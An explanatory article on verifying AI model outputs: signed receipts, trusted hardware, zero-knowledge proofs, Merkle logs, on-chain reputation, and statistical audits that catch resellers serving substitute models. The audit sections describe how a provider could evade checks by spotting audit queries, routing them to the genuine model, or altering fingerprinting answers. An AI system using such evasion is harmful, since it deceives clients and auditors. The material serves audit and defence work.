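# Cryptographic attestation of AI model outputs and on-chain reputation for AI agents: what can be verified and what cannot

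## What an attestation claims and the tools it is built from

An attestation of an AI model's output is checkable evidence for a claim about how the output was produced, usually that it came from a particular model or program. The evidence can be a digital signature, a report from specialised hardware or a mathematical proof. On-chain reputation is a public record of how clients rated the past jobs of an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts, uses tools or sells work through its own accounts. The ratings are stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Attestation and on-chain reputation both exist because someone who buys a model's work over a network receives the text but can't see how it was produced.

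Suppose a buyer pays an agent to review a proposed change to a program. The agent returns a page of comments ending in "no serious bugs found", with a note attributing the review to Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic. The buyer has some reason to care which model wrote it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers traced a bug in the company's own coding product in April 2026, then ran its automatic reviewer over the code changes responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. One bug is weak evidence for comparing two models, but the buyer is paying for this kind of difference.

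### Eight claims in one sale

The note on the review bundles together several claims that need different evidence:

1. Who signed the record that came with the review.
2. Whether anyone altered that record afterwards.
3. Which program ran: the software that took in the code, assembled the prompt and called the model.
4. Which weights ran. Weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that make one model different from another.
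5. Whether the output followed from that program and those weights, or whether someone typed it, edited it or copied it from an older job.
6. Whether the answer is true, which here means that the code has no serious bugs.
7. Whether acting on it is safe. A change can be free of bugs and still delete a customer's data, if that is what its author wrote it to do.
8. Whether the agent will do as well next time.

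Each tool in use today covers only some of these. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by blockchain researchers, reduce the technical core of the problem to one equation, Output = Program(Input). In their example, a user asks a chatbot about an odd medical symptom and gets back a demand for 0.24 ether, a cryptocurrency. With a certificate that the equation holds, the user could tell whether the real system wrote that answer or an intruder had tampered with it. But the equation also holds for a poor program. If Opus 4.7 overlooks a bug, an untampered run still produces a valid attestation of the wrong review.

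Careful designs attest to each claim separately. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a scheme for running a model on several parties' private data. One signed statement certifies that the computation used the agreed input, and another certifies that the agreed model produced the output from that input. A third covers a monitor, a second model that judges whether the output leaks anything private. This statement certifies that the monitor gave a particular verdict on that output, but the verdict may still be wrong.

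Predicting an agent's future performance requires repeated testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether an agent succeeds or fails the same way each time it attempts a task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent attempted each of 87 tasks five times and passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. A client who had seen a single success could not have known whether the agent would pass that task every time, and no signature or proof about that one job would have helped.

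### What determines a model's output

To a first approximation, a language model's output y is a function of four things:

y = f(W, p, s, r)

W stands for the weights and p for the full prompt, including any system prompt (instructions that a provider or an agent places before the client's text and often keeps hidden). The sampling settings s control how the software chooses among possible next words, and the random seed r is the starting value from which it generates its random numbers.

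The model writes one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, one of the sampling settings. Suppose the only possible tokens are "safe", with a score of 2, and "unsafe", with a score of 1. The probability of "safe" is 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "safe" if the number is below that probability. If it draws 0.80, the review reads "unsafe" at T = 1 and "safe" at T = 0.5, even though the weights, prompt and seed are the same.

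In real systems, the output depends on more than these four inputs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the outputs of commercial models, also lists the number format of the weights, the rules for splitting text into tokens and the rules for when to stop. Small rounding differences between runs on the same kind of chip can change the text too, so even a client who knew all four inputs could not always reproduce y exactly.

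A provider can change any of these inputs without the client seeing it. The weights are the obvious target, because large models are expensive to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers' incentives to serve a smaller model, or a quantized one whose weights use fewer bits, under the advertised name. It also describes a more innocent possible motive, which is to move requests to a less busy model under heavy load. A model's own answer about what it is is weak evidence, since identity questions became much less reliable when Cai and colleagues gave three non-LLaMA models a system prompt saying they were LLaMA, from Meta.

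A model's prompt and settings affect its output even when the weights stay the same. The bug in Anthropic's coding product was one of three changes behind weeks of complaints about quality. Anthropic had first lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. The bug then discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. Finally, engineers added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, which lowered performance by 3% in a later test. The company's programming interface (API) and its inference layer, the software that runs the models, were unaffected, so a check that the right weights were running would have passed throughout.

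*The name is not the model*, a forum post of June 2026, reports a larger gap. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to one Google model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, by two routes. Eleven AI graders judged 57% of the answers harmful on one route and 12% on the other. A later test still found a gap between two routes that reported the same version string. Some of the variation was due to chance, since 36 of the 100 decisions to comply or refuse flipped between two runs on one route, but the overall gap remained. The post covers only one model name and one reseller, and its author could not tell whether the weights, a hidden prompt or something else differed. If the difference was in the prompt, a hash of the weights would not have revealed it.

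Model switching is sometimes disclosed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when safety checks flag a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, for example as offensive hacking, an Opus model may answer instead, with a notice and a label. On the API, this happens only if the developer has opted in. The checks also cover files the model reads, so a code review could plausibly trigger them. Someone who buys that review from an agent has no direct contact with Anthropic, and learns of the switch only if the agent reports it.

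### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the input is a single digit or a file of model weights. Even similar inputs produce hashes that look unrelated. In an example from *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), the hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. There is no known practical way to recover an arbitrary input from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two inputs with the same hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence of identical data. For a model, that means identical stored files. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in the draft internet standard *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, cautions that the model in memory can differ numerically from the files, for example through quantization, and that a model with the correct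 hash can still give wrong or harmful answers.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data in advance without revealing it. For example, two reviewers could avoid copying each other by each publishing a hash of their verdict, then revealing the verdicts for everyone to check. A plain hash would fail if the only possible verdicts were "approve" and "reject", because anyone could hash both words and compare the results with the published hash. Chueayen (2026), in the draft standard *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, warns of the same weakness when a receipt contains the hash of a guessable request. The usual remedy is to hash the verdict together with a long random number and reveal both later. A provider can similarly commit to a model's weights while keeping them secret.

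A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key, which it keeps secret, to sign a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent signs "Review 17: no serious bugs found" and someone deletes the word "no", the check fails. Chueayen points out that a passing check shows only that the holder of the private key attested to these fields. It does not show which organisation holds the key, unless the verifier got the public key from a source it already trusts. The signer also fills in the time and the model's name, so a validly signed record can contain "model: Opus 4.7" even if a different model ran, or none did.

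A blockchain is a log that people can add entries to but can't remove entries from without being noticed. Many computers hold copies and follow a common procedure to agree on which entries to add next. They group entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before. Suppose block 100 holds a one-star rating of an agent. Anyone who changes it to five stars also changes the hash of block 100, which then no longer matches the value in block 101, so the other computers reject the altered copy. As Allen and colleagues put it, a blockchain offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". An entry stating that model X gave answer Z to question Y does not even establish that X ran.

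A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run by the same computers that validate the chain. One could hold the buyer's fee, release it to the agent once the buyer signs an acceptance, and refund it if no acceptance arrives within seven days. It can read the signature and the date because both are on the chain, but it cannot inspect the reviewed code or judge the review. Running a large model inside a contract would be far too expensive, since every validating computer repeats every step. The model has to run elsewhere, and the contract needs evidence of what happened there. Agent registries use smart contracts to store identities and ratings.

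Two other tools are meant to verify the computation itself. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that runs code the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes that code and signs the hash so that a remote party can check which program ran.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. The provider commits to the weights once, then returns an output with a proof that those weights produced it.

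Researchers have designed certificates that tie a single output to its input, the model's weights and the TEE where the model ran. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found no vendor offering these certificates as a product as of September 2026.

### Whom must the verifier trust, and for what?

Any such scheme has three roles. The provider runs the model and returns its outputs, the client sends the request and receives the output, and the verifier checks the evidence. One party can hold more than one role. In the code-review sale, the buyer is the agent's client, and the agent is a client of the company that runs the model. The verifier might be the buyer, an auditor a year later, or the smart contract that holds the fee. What a verifier can check depends on the information it has. For example, comparing the request with a hash in the record requires the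 original request, which the buyer may have kept but an auditor may lack.

Attestation schemes differ in who must be trusted, and for what. Song describes a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A TEE moves the trust to the chip maker. To replay a request, or run the claimed model on it again, a verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. A client of a closed commercial model has none of these in full.

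| Tool | What the verifier can establish | Whom it must trust, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this record | The signer, for every fact in the record; the source of the public key, for whose key it is |
| Commitment | The data match a value that someone fixed earlier | Whoever linked that value to a model's name |
| Blockchain | The entry has stood unaltered since a given block | Enough of the validating computers, to follow the rules; the entry's author, for its content |
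| TEE | A program with a known hash ran and produced the output | The chip maker, for sound hardware and honest keys; the data centre's operator, for keeping attackers away from the chips |
| Replay | The output fits the claimed model, prompt and settings | Whoever reruns the model, for an honest report; the source of the weights, prompt and seed, for supplying the right ones |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The output followed from the committed weights | The proof system, for sound mathematics and software; whoever linked the commitment to a model's name |

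A commitment does not by itself establish which model the weights belong to. Even with a flawless zero-knowledge proof, a buyer would have to take Anthropic's word that the committed weights are those of Opus 4.7, because the company keeps them secret. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so the buyer can download them and compute the commitment independently. Allen and colleagues consider this a sound use for blockchains, since a developer can post the hash of an open model on one and users can check their copies against it.

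## Resold model access and what can be learned from the answers alone

No vendor yet sells certificates that tie an output to a model's weights, so a client who doubts the model name on an invoice has to judge by the answers. Clients have the most reason for doubt when they buy from a reseller, because the reseller, as well as the original provider, can change the model, the prompt or the settings.

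### The shadow API audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, examines this market. It uses the term "shadow API" for a service that sells access to well-known models under its own credentials, gets around the developer's regional restrictions and does not disclose where it sends requests. The definition excludes documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter that disclose their routing.

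To find such services, the team started with the 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, that had public code. They identified 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, collected new shadow addresses from the projects they found, and repeated this until no more appeared. By December 2025 they had found 17 services, used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The search could only find services that appear in public code, so the market may well be larger.

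The team chose three services, labelled A, E and H, because they were popular, open to the public and offered all the model families it wanted to study. It tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model name at one service). As a baseline, it sent the same prompts to the official API of each model's developer.

Google's Gemini-2.5-flash had the largest drop. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. On a legal test it lost 40 to 43 percentage points. Other endpoints stayed close to the baseline, and service E lost only 2.64 points on average in mathematics and science. A client could reasonably avoid a service because of such scores, but couldn't tell from them whether a different model caused the drop.

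### Fingerprinting a model with eight queries

To identify the models, the team used LLMmap, a tool from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*. Asking a model for its name doesn't work well, even when nobody has told it to lie. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, claimed to be GPT-3, and Pasquini and colleagues put such mistakes down mainly to training on the outputs of other companies' models. But wrong answers are still useful, because different models tend to be wrong in different ways. The tool works as follows:

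1. The auditor sends eight fixed queries, which the developers picked from a pool of about 50. The pool included questions about the model itself ("Who created you?"), harmful requests that provoke a refusal, and sentences that mix several languages.
2. A program converts each query and its answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style.
3. A small neural network condenses the eight pairs into one list of numbers, the model's signature.
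4. The software compares this signature with stored signatures of known models and reports the nearest.

The developers trained the network on 42 models, each with 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software, so that it would learn what stays the same when the set-up changes. It identified the right model 91% of the time on set-ups it had not seen. Accuracy was 81% for models that were not in the training data and had only a stored signature. A variant that can only choose from the 42 models reached 95%.

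In the shadow API audit, 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed, meaning their nearest signature belonged to a model other than the advertised one. Another three (12.50%) were nearest to the advertised model's signature, but more than 1.25 times as far from it as the official API was. Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. At a 3% false-flag rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11. However, a reseller that adds a hidden prompt to the right model might fail more often than the honest endpoints in this test.

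According to the paper, a match "supports but does not prove backend identity", and it does not show that the operator intended to deceive anyone. The models sold as GPT-5 by services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official API on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Small models usually do badly on AIME. Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, scored 3.33% in the paper's test, so GLM-4-9B probably did not write those mathematics answers. The services may have sent different requests to different models, or the software may have picked the closest match on its list, even if it was poor. The second explanation is plausible because the matches were at distances of 20.88 and 23.50, compared with 13.14 between the official GPT-5 and its own signature. Cost-cutting doesn't explain every mismatch, since the model sold as GPT-5-mini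 by service H matched the more expensive GPT-5.

Passing the check is also weak evidence of good service. The model sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched that name at all three services, even though its medical score had collapsed at each. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its thinking switched off or sharply reduced. Each service agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of MedQA answers. Such similar rates suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting, but the audit could not establish one.

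### Testing whether two sources of text differ

An auditor can also test whether an endpoint behaves like a trusted reference without identifying the model it runs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of comparing two samples. The reference can be a local copy of an open-weight model or the same API at an earlier date. The auditor sends the same prompts to both with the same settings, for example 25 prompts with ten answers each.

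The next step is to measure how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test compares three averages of k:

D = k(reference, reference) + k(API, API) − 2 × k(reference, API)

Suppose two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two API answers share 14, and a reference answer and an API answer share only 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the same model had written everything, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To judge whether 8 is large, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates D, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 8 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

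A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical mark hidden in the text. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The test can't distinguish whether a difference comes from another model, a different number format or a faulty setting. It can also miss a substitute that resembles the original model. In the trial with known models, Zhang and colleagues found that it missed 18.67% of swaps.

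Sending each prompt ten times creates a pattern that a provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt only once. For every prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the API and many, say 100, from a local copy of the claimed model. The auditor then uses the local copy to score all 101 answers. Each token in an answer is ranked among all possible next tokens by the probability the local copy assigns them, so the most probable token has rank 1 and a surprising one might have rank 500. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.

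The auditor then calculates the API answer's percentile, which is the share of local answers with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local ones, the percentile is 0.37. If the API runs the same model as the local copy, its answer is one more draw from the same source, so its percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the API runs a different model, its answers may contain more tokens that are unlikely under the local copy, which pushes the percentiles towards 1. After a few hundred prompts, a standard test can check whether the percentiles are too uneven to be chance.

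The prompts can be ordinary user messages, which makes the audit hard to recognise. With the same number of API calls, Zhu and colleagues' test detected quantization, fine-tuning and hidden system prompts more often than Gao's. But the auditor needs a local copy of the model and its token probabilities, so the test can't be used on closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, which are the main products of shadow APIs.

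### Quantized models and partial swaps

These tests are best at detecting when a whole model has been replaced by an unrelated one. Researchers had trained text classifiers that could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues later trained classifiers to separate four models from their own quantized versions, using 10,000 examples of each, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.

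Standard benchmarks were little better at detecting a swap. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its quantized version scored 77.84%. A client may lose little from a swap that hardly changes the scores, but the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.43% to 15.24% on a mathematics test when quantized. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

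Studies disagree about how well Gao's test detects quantized models. Gao and colleagues found it strong against most forms of quantization, but Cai and colleagues found that its power against quantized versions of smaller models was below 20% and often near 5%. The difference is hard to explain, because both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and a temperature of 1. For larger models, where the test initially had more power, Cai and colleagues mixed answers from the quantized model with genuine ones. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, power dropped to about 5%, which is also how often the test flags an honest provider.

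Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token gave a much clearer signal, but many providers don't return these probabilities, and the comparison also requires a local copy of the model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider, and they considered trusted hardware the most robust remedy.

### Audits in 2026

Two newer methods need only text from the API, work on closed models and can detect partial swaps. Both rely on language models being bad at making random choices. When asked to pick a random number, a model picks some numbers far too often, and which numbers these are varies between models.

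*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses five prompts, each asking for a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times, counts the choices and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 5,000 stored answers from the official API. A formula then combines the results for the five prompts into one. The paper tests the audit on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, covering all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a different actual model. For the four claimed models studied most closely, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Its 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-off $0.06 to $0.96 for the stored answers.

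*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method in which an auditor prompts the service for random digits or strings. A classifier trained on answers from known models scores how unusual each answer would be for the claimed model, and an answer that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a "tell". The auditor can run a small pilot on known models to estimate how often tells occur, then calculate how many queries the real audit needs.

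A simulation of partial swaps mixed real answers from 17 commercial models. When a substitute model supplied 30% of the answers, an audit of 80 queries detected it 85% of the time on average, and 1.7% of honest streams triggered a false alarm. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which the pilot had marked as too hard to separate. Many of those pairs were closely related models. A looser standard requires a batch with some swapped answers to look more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time. To meet it, the typical audit needed about 64 queries when 5% of the answers were swapped, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%.

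Zhang, Zhang and Qin also ran the rank-based test on 20% swaps, and it did only slightly better than chance. However, Zhu and colleagues designed that test for ordinary messages, and the comparison used a random-string prompt that suits IRIS.

Both new methods can also estimate the share of swapped answers. IRIS came within about 4 percentage points when the substitute was one of its known models. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, when half the answers were swapped, the typical error was about 6 points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. Neither team has shown such accuracy on a live reseller whose true share of swapped answers was known.

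This sensitivity means that harmless changes can also trigger an alarm. Miao and colleagues kept the claimed model in place and changed only its set-up. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. With moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in a structured format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers of the same open-weight model and found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and low-level software. If almost any two providers differ, detecting a difference does little to help a client identify fraud. The client also has to ask how large the difference is and which known model would explain it.

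### A provider that swaps one request in twenty

Suppose a provider sells 1,000 code reviews a month under the name of an expensive model, and sends a random 5% of all requests to a cheap one. An auditor prepares an IRIS-style test and finds in a pilot that 60% of the cheap model's answers are tells. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the expensive model never produced a tell, a single one would prove the swap, and the chance of seeing at least one in m queries would be:

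1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.6)^m

With m = 100, this is 95%. But real models overlap, and if 1% of the expensive model's answers are also tells, an honest provider would produce at least one tell in 100 queries 63% of the time. The auditor therefore has to require more than one. Requiring four tells keeps false alarms below 2%, but the audit then detects the swap only 56% of the time. With 250 queries and a threshold of six tells, it detects the swap 93% of the time, with false alarms at 4%. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, those 250 queries would cost a few cents.

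A small swap is therefore detectable, and it gains the provider little, since replacing 5% of the requests saves at most 5% of the running costs. The main weakness is that the audit assumes the provider treats audit queries like any others. A provider can easily spot a customer who asks for a random digit 250 times, and it will pass if it sends those requests to the expensive model, even if it sends the code reviews to a cheaper one. It could also start swapping models after the audit. In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, a provider that knew LLMmap's queries cut the tool's accuracy by more than half by altering the answers to two kinds of query, though the auditor could recover by switching to other kinds. The rank-based test uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognise, but it works only for open-weight models.

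Suppose the audit works perfectly, and the buyer of one review, number 17, learns that the provider swaps exactly 5% of requests. The buyer still doesn't know which model wrote review 17, only that there is a 5% chance it was the cheap one. The same chance applies to each of the other 999 reviews.

The tells don't establish which model wrote review 17, because the auditor measured them on random digits, not code reviews. Even if someone found equally good tells for reviews, they would appear in about 30 of the 50 swapped reviews and 9 or 10 of the 950 genuine ones. If a buyer rejected every review with a tell, about a quarter of the rejected reviews would be genuine, and the buyer would still accept about 20 from the cheap model. An auditor overcomes such errors by collecting more answers from the endpoint, but that would only give the buyer a better estimate of the 5% swap rate. Either model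 could still have written review 17, and to find out which one did, the buyer would need evidence created along with the review and tied to its exact text.

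## Signed receipts and logs for single model outputs

A signed receipt is the simplest evidence a provider can create along with an output. The software that returns review 17 hashes the text, puts the hash in a short record with other details, such as the model's name, and signs the record. Anyone with the review and the right public key can check that the record refers to this exact text. Whether they can trust the model's name in the record depends on who signed it and what else they can check.

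The receipt formats by Tsyrulnikov and Chueayen are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. No IETF working group has adopted either draft. Both aim for "informational" status, so they would not become standards even if the IETF published them. Drafts expire after six months unless the author renews them. Tsyrulnikov's July 2026 revision expires on 6 January 2027, and Chueayen's August revision expires on 9 February. A notice on the IETF's website lists Tsyrulnikov as the holder of a related patent or the applicant for one, which may matter to companies considering his format.

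### The fields of an AIR receipt

Tsyrulnikov designed the Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) for models that run inside a TEE. A program in the TEE loads the model, answers one request and issues one receipt, usually smaller than a kilobyte. The format relies on the hardware's hash of that program, called a measurement, and on the signed version of that hash, called a quote.

A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones. These are the main ones:

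| Field | Content | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Any text the operator chooses | Nothing |
| Model hash | A hash of the model's files | A hash of a trusted copy |
| Request hash and response hash | Hashes of the data that went in and came out | The client's own copies |
| Measurements | Hashes of the code in the TEE | The quote |
| Quote hash | A hash of the quote, which travels separately | The quote |
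| Time | The program's clock reading when the model finished | Nothing |
| Receipt number | A random value, unique to the receipt | Numbers the verifier has already seen |
| Nonce (optional) | A random value that the client sent with the request | The value the client sent |

The signature covers every field, and the right-hand column shows which fields a verifier can confirm and which it has to trust. The program itself copies the measurements into the receipt, so a verifier has to compare them with the quote before relying on them as hardware evidence.

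The receipt has no separate fields for several things that affect an output, including the system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. The program also defines which data count as "the request", and may leave out a hidden system prompt. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could add these details. A verifier could then reject a receipt that lists the wrong temperature, but generally couldn't rerun the request to confirm that the model used the listed one, because reruns don't always match.

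### How a verifier checks the receipt

The draft sets out four stages, and a verifier must reject the receipt as soon as one fails:

1. **Format.** The receipt must have the right structure, be no larger than 65,536 bytes and name Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. It must not have any unsigned header fields.
2. **Signature.** The verifier checks the signature with a public key that it obtained separately. It must not read the fields until this check succeeds.
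3. **Fields.** Every required field must be present and have the right type and length. An unknown or duplicate field means rejection.
4. **Policy.** The verifier applies its own requirements. The buyer of review 17 might insist on a certain model hash, a time within the last hour, the nonce it sent and a receipt number it has not seen before.

A receipt that passes all four checks is well formed, has a valid signature and meets the buyer's policy. It could still come from an ordinary computer with no TEE, so Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers from presenting a pass as evidence that the program ran in one.

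To establish that, the verifier has to obtain the quote and check that its signature traces back to Amazon or Intel, whose hardware the draft supports. The quote's hash must match the one in the receipt, and the quote must contain, or commit to, the public key that verified the receipt. The measurements in the quote and the receipt must also match. On Intel hardware, the measurements that identify the application are in optional fields, so the verifier has to require them. Otherwise a program could omit them and still pass the comparison.

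Matching measurements show only which program ran, so the verifier also needs a list of programs it accepts. It must reject hardware that is in debugging mode or has outdated security, and it needs the nonce or the receipt number to detect old receipts presented as new.

If every check passes, an acceptable program inside a TEE held the key that signed the receipt. Linking the review to the model also requires assuming that this program hashes the data it actually processed. The hashes identify the request and response texts, but a faulty program could pair a request with an answer from another job. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, has to read the program's code to rule this out. The hardware usually produces the quote when the program starts, so the quote doesn't show when the program wrote review 17.

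So far the format has had only small trials. The draft lists only implementations from Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's own organisation, and rates the main one as a demonstration. In February 2026, Cyntrisec tested it on Amazon's hardware and on two set-ups in Google's cloud, but it has built the full set of hardware checks only for Amazon's. One of the Google machines had an Nvidia H100, a chip for running large models, but the receipt covered only the ordinary processor. A buyer of a large model's output would need separate evidence about the chips that did most of the computation.

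### A receipt that needs no trusted hardware

Chueayen proposes a simpler receipt for decisions made by a gateway, a program many companies use to decide whether a request may go to a model. If someone later questions a decision, the company being questioned is often the one that kept the record. The receipt contains a hash of the request, the model's name, the company policies that applied and an outcome such as "allowed" or "blocked". The gateway's operator signs it with Ed25519, and a verifier can check it offline without special hardware.

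In the code-review sale, the receipt could show that the operator attested to letting the request through to Opus 4.7. But because the receipt contains no hash of the output, the agent could attach it to any review. The draft expressly does not claim that a decision was "correct, safe, lawful, or free of model ...". The receipt also doesn't establish whether the named model ran or whether the operator left other decisions out of the record.

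The receipt includes the public key needed to check it, but a forger could include their own key, so the verifier must still compare the included key with one from a trusted source.

### What a provider's own signature is worth

If Anthropic signed every API output together with a hash of the request and the model's name, a reseller without the private key could not attach a valid Anthropic signature to an answer from a cheap model it ran itself. This would prevent much of the fraud in the shadow API market, at least for clients who insisted on the signature.

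Anthropic could still sign a receipt that names the wrong model, but it couldn't easily deny having signed it, which makes statistical audits more useful. The provider in the earlier example swapped the model for 5% of 1,000 reviews. If it had signed a receipt naming the expensive model for each review, an audit that revealed the swaps would show that about 50 of the receipts were false. The client still couldn't tell which ones, but it would have written evidence for a refund claim or a lawsuit.

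Today's APIs generally don't give clients signed evidence that ties an output to its request, which *AEX* (2026), a proposal from March, describes as a "missing layer". An encrypted web connection lets a client check that it is talking to Anthropic's server, but the client can't later prove to an auditor what the server sent. Anthropic's API does attach a signature to the reasoning that Claude produces before an answer, so that the company's servers can recognise the reasoning as genuine when a client sends it back, but clients can't check the signature themselves.

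*AEX* would add a signed statement to the ordinary API response. In the code-review sale, the buyer sends code to an agent, which builds a longer prompt around it, so the prompt's hash doesn't match anything the buyer has. *AEX* would have each intermediary sign a receipt for the changes it made to the request or the output. The buyer could then follow the receipts back to the model's provider, but would have to trust every party that signed one.

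Some services choose a model for each request, so a receipt with a single model name can be misleading. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes "route receipts" for these services. OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring software, already has separate fields for the model a client requested and the model that responded.

Signatures on media files are more common. Under C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, a file carries a signed record of its origin and edits. OpenAI has added these records to its images since 2024. Screenshots don't copy the records, and many social media sites strip them from uploads, so a missing record is weak evidence that an image didn't come from AI. A buyer of code reviews is in a better position because it can make a valid receipt a condition of payment and keep the receipt separately from the text.

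### Append-only logs

A provider that signs receipts can still delete embarrassing ones from its own files. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls logs on a provider's server "self-certifying", because the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could change it. The paper proposes linking each record to the hash of the previous one, as a blockchain does with its blocks. But to confirm that one record belongs to the chain, an auditor may have to check every record after it, which is slow if there are a million.

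A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The log's operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many. The operator repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. Suppose a log has eight entries and review 17 is the third. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes:

- the hash of entry 4
- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
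- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The buyer hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn and compares the final value with the root. If they match, the review's receipt is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of N entries, where N is a power of two, the size with SHA-256 is:

proof size = log₂(N) × 32 bytes

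A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 million bytes.

A log like this reveals later edits as long as someone other than the operator has kept an old root. If the operator changes the third entry from "one serious bug" to "no serious bugs", the root changes too. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which uses a Merkle log for descriptions of the tools that AI systems call, has a guarantee that depends on a secure hash function and on roots being exported and preserved. An operator with the only copy of the old root could edit an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original.

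The operator could also keep two logs, showing the buyer one with a clean review and an auditor another whose review reports a serious bug. Each log would pass every check by itself. The buyer and the auditor would discover the deception only by comparing roots, since two honest copies of the same length have the same root. Publishing each root on a blockchain makes the comparison easier, because everyone can then look up the same value.

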